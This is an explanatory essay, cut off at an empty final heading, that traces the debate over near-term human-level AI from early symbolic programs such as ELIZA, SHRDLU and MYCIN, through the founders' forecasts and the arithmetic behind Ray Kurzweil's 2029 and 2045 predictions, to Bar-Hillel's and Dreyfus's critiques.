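# The case against near-term human-level AI, from the first programs to the dispute over Ray Kurzweil's predictions

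## Strong AI, the early programs and the first predictions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do tasks for which people need intelligence. Its most ambitious goal is human-level AI, a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, several of the field's founders thought this was a few decades away at most. Critics have argued ever since that it is far off or impossible, mainly by pointing to the weaknesses of the programs of their time. Their main opponent in recent decades has been Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who expects human-level AI by 2029.

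The phrase "strong AI", common in this dispute, has two meanings. Kurzweil uses it for machine intelligence at or above the human level. He contrasts it with narrow AI, which "performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence to perform" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). A chess program is narrow AI however well it plays. The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), uses "strong AI" for the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", one that literally understands things. He contrasts this with weak AI, the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, which he did not object to.

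A machine could meet Kurzweil's definition of strong AI without meeting Searle's. Searle imagined a program whose answers in Chinese were indistinguishable from a native speaker's, and argued that running it would still involve no understanding of Chinese. So even a machine that could do every intellectual job by 2029 would not refute his position. The dispute over dates concerns strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, which is about what machines will be able to do.

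### How the early programs worked

Most of the famous early programs belong to symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit symbols for things such as blocks, theorems or microbes, and explicit rules for reasoning about them. Many of the researchers also believed that human thinking is itself rule-governed symbol manipulation. If so, a program that manipulated symbols the right way would be doing what people do when they think.

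In 1956, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, working at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the Rand Corporation, wrote one of the first of these programs, the Logic Theorist, which worked on symbolic logic. They gave it axioms and theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, and it found proofs for 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Trying every chain of steps would have taken far too long, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing success. *Allen Newell*, from This Could Be Important, describes one heuristic as working backwards from the goal to the steps that would have led there.

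Their next program, the General Problem Solver, turned another heuristic into a general method, means-ends analysis. The program compared its current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something blocked the action, removing the obstacle became a new subgoal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who has to get a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so the new subgoal is to telephone the shop. Newell and Simon could call the method general because it isn't specific to cars or schools. For each new kind of problem, though, a person first had to list the objects, the allowed actions and which action reduces which difference.

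ELIZA, the first chatbot, is the best example of a simple program producing impressive behaviour. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s, and its best-known version imitates a psychotherapist. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), the paper that introduced the program, works through what happens when someone types "It seems that you hate me".

Given the sentence "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA scans from left to right, looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords, and finds "you". The entry for "you" holds a list of templates, which the program tries until one fits. One template consists of any number of words, then "you", then any number of words, then "me". It divides the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template's rule for replying is to print "What makes you think I", then the third part, then "you",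 so the user reads "What makes you think I hate you". The program discards the first part and copies the third without using its meaning. The same rule would turn "It seems that you florb me" into "What makes you think I florb you".

ELIZA ranks its keywords, so a more important word later in a sentence can displace an earlier one. If the program finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark or goes back to something the user typed before. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", which contains no keyword. The program falls back on her earlier input and prints a question that reads like a therapist's insight, about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here.

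Weizenbaum was open about this. He picked the therapist's role because a therapist is "free to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". Someone who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. He pointed out that the person at the typewriter supplies the background knowledge and the reasoning.

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, was a much more elaborate program than ELIZA. It simulated a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and an arm to move them. A user could tell it in ordinary English to pick up a big red block, and it would first clear away whatever was on top. It could explain why it had moved something by naming the goal the move served. If the user told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" in the box, SHRDLU worked out which block "it"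 meant. It did this using a record of every object's shape, size, colour and position, along with rules of grammar and procedures that linked words to the record. Like ELIZA, SHRDLU had no information about boats, because its record covered only the table.

Expert systems applied the same approach to real problems instead of toy worlds. An expert system is a symbolic program that applies rules taken from human specialists in one narrow field. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to advise on bacterial infections. A typical rule said roughly that if the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, it is *Bacteroides* with certainty 0.6. MYCIN started from the question of which organism was responsible, found the rules that could answer it, and asked the doctor for any facts those rules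 needed. When two rules supported the same conclusion, it combined their certainties. If one rule gave 0.6 and another gave 0.5, the second closed half of the remaining 0.4 gap to full certainty, for a total of 0.8.

In a 1979 trial on ten meningitis cases, outside specialists approved of the treatments MYCIN recommended more often than those recommended by any of five Stanford faculty members. The specialists did not know whose advice they were reading. Other expert systems made money. R1 checked and completed customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook account quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

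### The founders' predictions

The most famous forecasts came well before SHRDLU and MYCIN, when there was very little evidence to base them on. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America that he and Newell had written together. It was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) and contained four predictions for the following ten years. A computer would "be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements.

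All four predictions had a deadline of late 1967, or 1968 counting from publication. The chess prediction came true about thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts. Simon acknowledged in the same speech that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". He also predicted, without giving a date, that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems the human mind has tackled.

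Chess mattered so much because several early researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. On that view, a champion chess program would be most of the way to general intelligence, and a ten-year forecast for chess implied that everything else would not take much longer.

Simon's other well-known prediction is that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, which makes it due in 1985, the year American Heritage (2001) gives. Muehlhauser traced it to a 1960 text, which would make it due in 1980. He also doubts that Simon was really forecasting human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in work that involves handling rough surroundings flexibly or dealing with others face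 to face. This seems too generous. Comparative advantage depends on who does a job at the lowest relative cost, so people can keep it even when machines are able to do every job. Simon himself distinguished what machines could do technologically from what people would go on doing economically.

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, which puts the deadline between about 1992 and 1997. By 1982, according to *American Heritage*, Minsky was calling the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". He is also often credited with a much more extreme forecast from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest.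 Minsky denied having said it. His denial is easy to believe because the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong and credits a Stanford robot with feats far beyond its abilities, so the forecast should not count against him.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former codebreaker, was unusual in publishing a series of dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would start an explosion in science by designing better machines. By 1970 his estimate for a machine that outdoes every human intellect was 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved from 1979 to 1994 in eleven years, although the targets were not quite identical.

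Not all computer scientists agreed with the founders. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years and 32% in twenty to fifty years. The largest group, 42%, expected them more than fifty years later, after 2022. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, and that the excitement over expert systems in the 1980s was mostly about useful narrow products. Newell himself spent much of his later career working on what the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) calls the "limitations and inflexibilities" of the early programs.

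### Neural networks, the Turing test and Moore's law

Unlike MYCIN, today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which learn from data. A network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on an output that depends on the sum. For a symbolic program to recognise the letter A, somebody has to write rules that describe two slanting strokes meeting at the top with a bar between them, plus all the exceptions for odd handwriting. The makers of a neural network instead show it thousands of labelled letters. At first its guesses are random. After each batch of guesses, a procedure calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds the network recognises letters that were not in its training data, although nobody has written a rule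 for A or could easily find one among the weights. A language model is a network trained in this way on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so the text itself supplies the right answers.

The idea is almost as old as symbolic AI. In 1963 the mathematician Claude Shannon thought it important in the long run but expected little spectacular from it for a decade or two, partly because the simulated networks of the day had a few thousand cells at best, while the brain has billions. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple versions of such networks could not do certain things, and funding for research on them nearly stopped. The early critics therefore mostly criticised symbolic programs.

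The Turing test is the usual standard in arguments about whether a machine has reached the human level. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, proposed it in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to be worth discussing. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, or around 2000, a computer would play this game so well that an average judge would pick correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. The length of the conversation and how hard the judge pushes matter a great deal, as the way ELIZA works suggests.

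In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years, at which the number grows 32-fold in a decade and about a thousandfold in two decades. This pattern, known as Moore's law, describes how the industry has performed and is not a physical law. Because it concerns components, it does not by itself imply anything about intelligence, but the growth it describes gives programmers more computing power. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though unlikely, that the IBM 704, a large computer of the 1950s, could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. According to a comparison Muehlhauser cites, a smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

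Kurzweil saw this trend as a teenager in the 1960s, when IBM brought out a cheaper and more powerful machine nearly every year, as he recalls in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). According to Lemelson-MIT's *Raymond Kurzweil*, he later invented the first reading machine for the blind and the first software that could recognise printed characters in any ordinary typeface, and brought out the first commercial speech recogniser with a large vocabulary. Since the late 1980s he has argued in popular books that machines will overtake human intelligence in the first half of this century. He joined Google as a director of engineering in 2012.

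## Kurzweil's case for human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in the 1980s. In it he expected machines to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050, as he recalls in *The Singularity*, a talk he gave around 2001 for the online magazine Edge. By *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he had settled on 2029, and he has kept that date since. He explains his reasoning in that book, the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and two later books, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

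Kurzweil says very few specialists agreed with him at first. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he recalls a Stanford conference where about a thousand people discussed his forecast. They accepted that human-level AI would come, but on average they thought it would take a hundred years.

His argument has four premises:

1. The amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys grows exponentially. When one kind of technology reaches its limits, another takes over and the growth continues.
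2. The human brain does a finite amount of computation, and it is possible to estimate how much.
3. Researchers can get the software for human-level AI by working out how the brain does things and copying its methods.
4. A machine that matches people will also have the usual advantages of computers, such as speed and the ability to copy what it has learned, so it will soon surpass them.

Kurzweil uses the growth of computing and the size of the brain to estimate when hardware will be powerful enough, then uses his claim about software to get a date for human-level AI. He expects a much bigger change, the singularity, about fifteen years later, partly because of the extra advantages machines have.

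### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself rises. In his answer to Edge's 2004 question *What's Your Law?*, he attributes this to positive feedback, in which people use the better methods from one stage to create the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous generation of chips.

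He thinks most people miss this because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. One of his examples, quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, is the sequencing of the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it, and many expected the rest to take a century or more. But if the yearly output doubles, the total after n years is 2ⁿ − 1 ten-thousandths. The work is about 1% complete after seven years and 82% complete after thirteen, and it is finished in the fourteenth. If 1990 is the first year, the fourteenth is 2003, when the project ended. The same review criticizes Kurzweil for picking the technologies that fit this pattern and leaving out the many that don't.

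Price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum buys, is what matters for AI. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, an article for Scientific American, Kurzweil calculated that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year when he was writing. A yearly doubling is faster than Moore's law because Kurzweil also counts the higher speed of smaller transistors. After two years, a chip has twice as many components, each working at twice the speed, so its power has quadrupled, which is equivalent to doubling every year.

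Moore's law has to end, because a transistor can't shrink much once it is a few atoms wide. Kurzweil accepts this but denies that it matters. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he describes the history of computing as a cascade of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then very fast, then levels off as its potential runs out. Vacuum tubes got smaller until engineers could not shrink them and still keep the vacuum. Transistors, a completely different device, then replaced them and began a new S-curve. Kurzweil counts five such technologies in the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. He expected flat chips to reach their limits between about 2011 and 2016, and three-dimensional ones to take over.

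All four transitions between the five technologies came in time to keep the curve going. Kurzweil also argues that the pressure to find a replacement grows as the limits of the current technology become clear. This is decent evidence for a fifth transition but doesn't guarantee one, since pressure also builds in fields where nobody finds a replacement.

Transport looks like one of those fields, because cars and aircraft stopped getting much faster decades ago. Kurzweil replied to Lanier that communication technology has met much of the need for travel, and that the exponential growth is specifically in the processing and movement of information. This makes the law narrower than it first sounds, but his AI forecast only requires it to hold for computing.

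### Thirty years that count as 140

Kurzweil also makes the much broader claim that the pace of technical progress as a whole doubles every decade. He used it at the end of his 2002 *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, where he wrote that the next thirty years would be like 140 years at the 2002 rate of progress. Kapor, a software entrepreneur, had bet against him on the Turing test.

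The figure comes out if each decade counts at the speed it reaches by its end. The speed is then 2 for the first decade, 4 for the second and 8 for the third, and 10 × (2 + 4 + 8) = 140. But progress would only reach double speed at the end of the first decade, so this counts too much. If each decade counts at its starting speed instead, the answer is 10 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 70, which is too little. With smooth growth the total is the area under the curve 2^(t/10) from year 0 to year 30:

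(10 / ln 2) × (8 − 1) ≈ 101 years.

On his assumption, then, thirty years would contain about a century of progress. He seems to have counted the same way in the Edge talk, where he predicts 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. Counting each of the ten decades at its final speed gives 20,460 years, while smooth growth gives about 14,800. In the reply to Kapor, he says that the past 140 years amounted to about 30 years at today's rate. This doesn't fit his assumption, because if the pace halves with each decade back, all of history adds up to at most 20 years at today's rate.

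These slips matter less than the lack of an agreed unit for measuring a year's worth of progress. People can look up the price of a calculation, but without a unit of progress it is hard to say what would count against the claim. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI does not depend on that claim.

### The computing power of a brain

Kurzweil's 2002 essay on why he expected to win the bet contains the simplest version of his brain estimate. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each neuron has about 1,000 connections to others, and each connection does about 200 calculations a second:

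10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

That is 20 million billion, the figure he also gives in the Edge talk. He estimates that electronics is ten million times faster than each connection, but the total is large because a hundred trillion connections work at the same time. This total assumes that the connections do the brain's important processing and that a simple calculation fairly represents what each one does.

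In the 2005 book he estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second for the human brain and used the top of the range to be safe. He gave a much higher figure, 10¹⁹, for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's mind. He put all of humanity at 10²⁶, which is 10¹⁶ each for ten billion people.

These numbers differ a lot, but the disagreement has little effect on the date. Around 2001 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing in about twenty years. Twenty yearly doublings multiply computing power by about a million, so he was assuming that a $1,000 computer of the time had roughly a millionth of the brain's capacity. If the brain has ten times the capacity he assumed, the date slips by 3.3 years, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3). A hundredfold underestimate delays it by 6.6 years. Even a thousandfold underestimate delays the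 hardware by only ten years, to about 2031, if price-performance really doubles every year.

The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time. The same millionfold gap takes twenty years to close if computing power doubles every year, thirty if every eighteen months, and forty if every two years. So a critic of the hardware forecast would do better to question the growth rate than the neuroscience.

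### Software from the brain

Kurzweil thinks a computer needs the right software, as well as enough speed, to become intelligent. In his 2005 book, he calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and describes the software of intelligence as even more critical. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, quotes the passage in its analysis *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

Kurzweil also agreed with much of what critics had said about symbolic AI. Kapor had pointed to the limitations of expert systems, and Kurzweil replied that "a lot of AI criticism is really criticism of this approach". He thought people are not especially good at applying logical rules and think too slowly to analyse most situations that way. He saw their strength as pattern recognition, his own field as an inventor. He therefore expected human-level AI to combine many parts, each built by a different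 method, and to bear very little resemblance to expert systems such as MYCIN.

He proposed to get those methods by reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its principles of operation well enough to rebuild them in a machine. Researchers would scan the brain in ever finer detail, use the data to model each region mathematically, and run the models on computers. According to the 2005 book, the resolution of brain scanning and the amount of data were both doubling every year. Kurzweil expected good models to follow soon after the data. Around 2001 he said that researchers already had detailed models of several dozen regions, and that the artificial versions behaved very much like the originals.

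His other evidence was weaker. He cited cochlear implants for deafness and implants for Parkinson's disease, and said the Parkinson's implants replace the neurons the disease destroys. Neither device shows that anyone understood how a region of the brain works. A cochlear implant does the work of part of the ear. The Parkinson's implants send electrical pulses into the brain, which can relieve symptoms without reproducing any of the dead cells' computation.

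A more basic problem, according to AI Impacts, is that Kurzweil argues the software will develop fast but never measures its progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. Scanning resolution can double every year while understanding grows much more slowly. Without a calculation for software like the one for hardware, his argument doesn't guarantee that the two will be ready at about the same time.

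In the original argument, the date seems to depend on software. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware in about 2021. In the same talk, he called it conservative to expect complete models of every brain region within thirty years, or by about 2031. In his 2005 book, he combined the two forecasts and predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. The 2029 date therefore leaves several years for software to catch up after the hardware arrives, and how many years to allow is a judgement.

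Kurzweil has since given a different account of how he arrived at 2029. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he said he had used his chart of computing costs. He treated better software as a multiplier, with total progress equal to hardware gains times software gains. This simpler argument leaves out the step his critics found hardest to believe.

### What machines add

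Kurzweil expects a machine with human-level abilities to need an education, as a child does, but it could learn hundreds or thousands of times faster, so twenty years of schooling might take a few weeks or days. Only one machine would need this education, because a computer can copy what it has learned to any number of others. A person who knows French cannot do this for a friend, who also has to study for years. The machine would also remember billions of facts exactly, while people struggle to remember a handful of phone numbers.

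For this reason he thinks machines will quickly pass the human level. AI Impacts objects that having some advantages over people doesn't make a machine better overall. That is correct if the machine is still worse at something important, but it is a weaker objection to the machine Kurzweil has in mind, which already matches people at everything.

### Why the singularity comes in 2045

The 2005 book defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that human life is "irreversibly transformed". AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation that places it in 2045. The calculation compares the computing power the world produces in one year with that of all human brains combined, 10²⁶ calculations per second. The table uses the lower end of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s.

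| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations a second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computing per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Calculations a second added in one year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times more |

Kurzweil does not consider the early 2030s a singularity, because he thinks adding one humanity's worth of computing a year would not expand intelligence profoundly enough. He thinks that would take a billion times as much computing.

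AI Impacts points out that this confuses two quantities. To compare human and machine intelligence, Kurzweil needs the total stock of working computers, but he calculates only one year's production. AI Impacts calls the gap minor, and arithmetic supports this. If each year's production has twice the power of the last, everything ever made adds up to at most twice the latest year's output (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Using the stock would bring the date forward by a year or less.

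AI Impacts also asks the harder question of why the threshold should be a billion. Machines that added the equivalent of all human thought every year would surely already be disruptive. Kurzweil gives no reason for preferring a billion to a thousand. At the growth rate in the table, a threshold of a thousand would move the singularity to about 2035.

That growth rate is also much higher than the one behind the hardware forecast. The computing power that $1,000 buys rises a billionfold between the two columns, which is thirty doublings in about fourteen years, or one every five or six months. Even from the top of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s, it would have to double every eight or nine months. If it doubled once a year, the billionfold increase would take thirty years, until the early 2060s. Yearly doubling is therefore enough for the hardware that the 2029 prediction requires, but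 the 2045 date depends on the rate of improvement continuing to rise.

### Kurzweil's position in 2026

The 2024 version of the argument rests mostly on one chart. It shows how many calculations per second one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, from 0.000007 in 1939 to 135 billion on a recent chip. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the result is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". The two figures are 54 doublings apart, or about one every eighteen months.

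A straight line on a logarithmic graph means that the doubling time has stayed constant. This is exponential growth, but Kurzweil described a rising rate of growth in Scientific American, and the 2045 calculation depends on it. At one doubling every eighteen months, the billionfold mark would fall in the 2070s.

In the same interview he said that matching human beings would take "about a trillion calculations per second". Taken literally, this is 20,000 times lower than his 2002 estimate. He may well have meant a trillion per dollar, since the chart shows calculations per second per dollar. If so, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ calculations per second, well within the range in the 2005 book. This reading also fits his 2029 prediction. Going from 135 billion in mid-2024 to a trillion takes just under three doublings, or a little over four years at the average pace, so it would happen in late 2028.

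Kurzweil's definition of the goal has become more demanding in some ways and looser in others. He told The Guardian, in remarks quoted by ZME Science, that human-level AI means matching the most skilled people in a field, and that machines would do so "in most respects" by 2029. A few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays or producing deep new philosophy, might take some years longer. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time, and defines it as AI that does everything any human can do, but better. In TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he describes it as doing what an expert in every field can do, all at once. No single person can do that, so his AGI is well above human-level AI in the ordinary sense. But because he allows for a few late skills, a machine with obvious gaps at the end of 2029 would not clearly prove him wrong.

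Kurzweil has shown no sign of moving the date. In *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he told BBC Science Focus that 2029 was starting to look like "a conservative view", since other experts were predicting AGI within two or three years. According to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 to deliver Robert A. Muh Award Lecture*, he wrote for a lecture at MIT in October 2025 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 "and then quickly soar past us". In September 2026 an article on the Hungarian technology site itmania.hu about his forecast of a millionfold gain in intelligence reported that he still held to 2029 and 2045, but it drew on the 2024 book, not a new interview.

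He has also kept 2045 as his date for the singularity, but with a different emphasis. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, the 2024 book places the singularity "some time in the 2040s" and treats it mainly as a merger of people with AI. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports that in the MIT lecture he predicted that tiny robots would enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to computers in the cloud. By 2045, he said, the merger would be complete and human intelligence would have grown a millionfold. The merger was already part of his thinking around 2001, but his 2005 calculation estimated how much computing power the world would produce, so a forecast about connecting brains to computers needs separate evidence.

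Several technology leaders, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, said during 2026 that the singularity had already begun. They mostly meant something different from what Kurzweil means by the term. As Kahn explains in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised it in 1993 for the point at which machines more intelligent than humans drive progress ever faster. Clark, who cited Vinge, meant scientific progress too fast for people to keep up with, which could begin without anyone having a computer in their head.

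Kurzweil is still working towards the merger. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian company that wants to link brains to computers without surgery. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that a user would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would then use them to read or stimulate neurons. The cap shown at the announcement was a non-working mock-up, and the company was still experimenting on mice.

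## The argument from the failures of early AI

Kurzweil extrapolates from the growth of computing power, whereas the older argument against human-level AI is based on programs that stopped improving. That argument took shape in machine translation, the most expensive branch of early AI research. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed the public a program that translated Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, describes how this small experiment raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

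### The box was in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on machine translation, came to think these hopes were an illusion. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his case on a short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy.

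To translate "The box was in the pen" into French, a translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or a child's playpen, because French has different words for the two. Grammar doesn't help, because the sentence has the same structure either way, and a dictionary just lists both meanings. Readers choose the playpen without noticing because they know roughly how big things are, and a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. No translation program of the time contained information about the sizes of things.

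Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their own knowledge to the text. In his example, a program that takes "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means a writing tool will interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but misinterpret "The inkstand was in the pen."

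His colleagues usually answered that somebody should give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. He accepted that people work these facts out when they need them instead of storing them, and that a machine might do the same. But he denied that anyone had a serious proposal for getting a machine to draw the right inference in the right circumstances. That was a fair description of research in 1960, but it is a much weaker claim than his opening one, that no "existing or imaginable program" could pick the right meaning of "pen". Today's language models, which get their knowledge of the world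 from text, do this easily.

Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers kept thinking they were nearly done. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible translations because its words can have several meanings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three possible meanings each, only 3⁴ = 81 translations remain. Almost all the work seems finished, but the four remaining words are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for this mistake. He expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to remain impossible.

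Bar-Hillel conceded that a whole scientific article might contain no sentence like the one about the pen, and he recommended that machines produce a first draft for human editors to correct. Two years later he was more pessimistic, and counted himself among a small but growing minority who were quite certain that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach that of qualified human translators", even for technical texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962). Oettinger (1963), who had built one of the first automatic dictionaries at Harvard, agreed with the main outlines of the critique.

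### Dreyfus on four stalled fields

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, extended the complaint to the whole of AI. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon (Brey, 2001). His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared the field to the alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

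Dreyfus thought he saw the same pattern throughout AI, with a dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. In chess, a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player in 1956 on a six-by-six board. The next year, a program for the IBM 704 played two passable amateur games on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon then wrote a more elaborate program, which a ten-year-old novice beat in 35 moves in October 1960. Dreyfus found no real improvement after that.

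Research on problem solving had followed the same pattern. The General Problem Solver could handle puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river, but in 1962 Newell listed basic difficulties in organising such programs and admitted that most were unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so by 1963. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research over ten years, which had mainly given researchers a better understanding of how complicated language is.

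Pattern recognition fits the curve less well, since Dreyfus himself wrote that it had "no simple early successes". Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and recognise some hand-printed letters. But a programmer nearly always had to decide in advance which features of a letter the machine should check.

Dreyfus scorned the idea that all this was at least progress. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of a leading anthology on AI, had defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus wrote that by that definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy: treating early success on an easy part of a problem as evidence that the same path leads to the goal.

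### Three things people do

In the more original part of the paper, Dreyfus argued that people get around the difficulties that stopped the programs because they process information in three ways that the programs did not.

Dreyfus used the term fringe consciousness for an awareness of things one isn't attending to, like a ticking clock that a person notices only when it stops. His evidence was a transcript Simon had published of a chess player thinking aloud. The player says of a rook, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then starts working through moves and replies. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human player examines far fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player cannot have found the rook by checking everything. They assumed that he had searched unconsciously, using good rules of thumb. Dreyfus asked why a player with such a fast and accurate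 unconscious search would then switch to a slow and clumsy conscious one. He thought that the player sees the whole board at the edge of attention, which makes some areas look promising or dangerous, and counts out moves only after he has "zeroed in" on one of them.

Later work on chess experts has raised some problems for this idea. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) quote a critic who argues that chess research going back to the 1940s contradicts the Dreyfus brothers' 1980s theory that experts act purely by intuition. The objection applies less to the 1965 version, in which players do not rely on intuition alone.

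The second ability is telling the essential from the accidental. One of Newell, Shaw and Simon's logic programs planned by solving a simplified version of a problem and then using the solution as a guide to the full one. The simplification depended on knowing which of twelve logical operations made large changes and which made small ones. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had sorted the operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran. In his view, that sorting was the insight the program was supposed to explain. This is a good criticism, and it applies to a lot of early AI, because it is hard to know how much of the intelligence belongs to a program when a person has already put the problem into the right form.

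The third ability is tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one distance when said to a child in a crowd and another when said to a fellow scientist at a nuclear test site. People interpret the phrase only as precisely as the situation requires. A translation program had to settle the meaning completely or print every possible reading. Dreyfus thought that recognising a face or a painter's style took all three abilities at once, and that this was why pattern recognition was so hard.

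### A limit in principle

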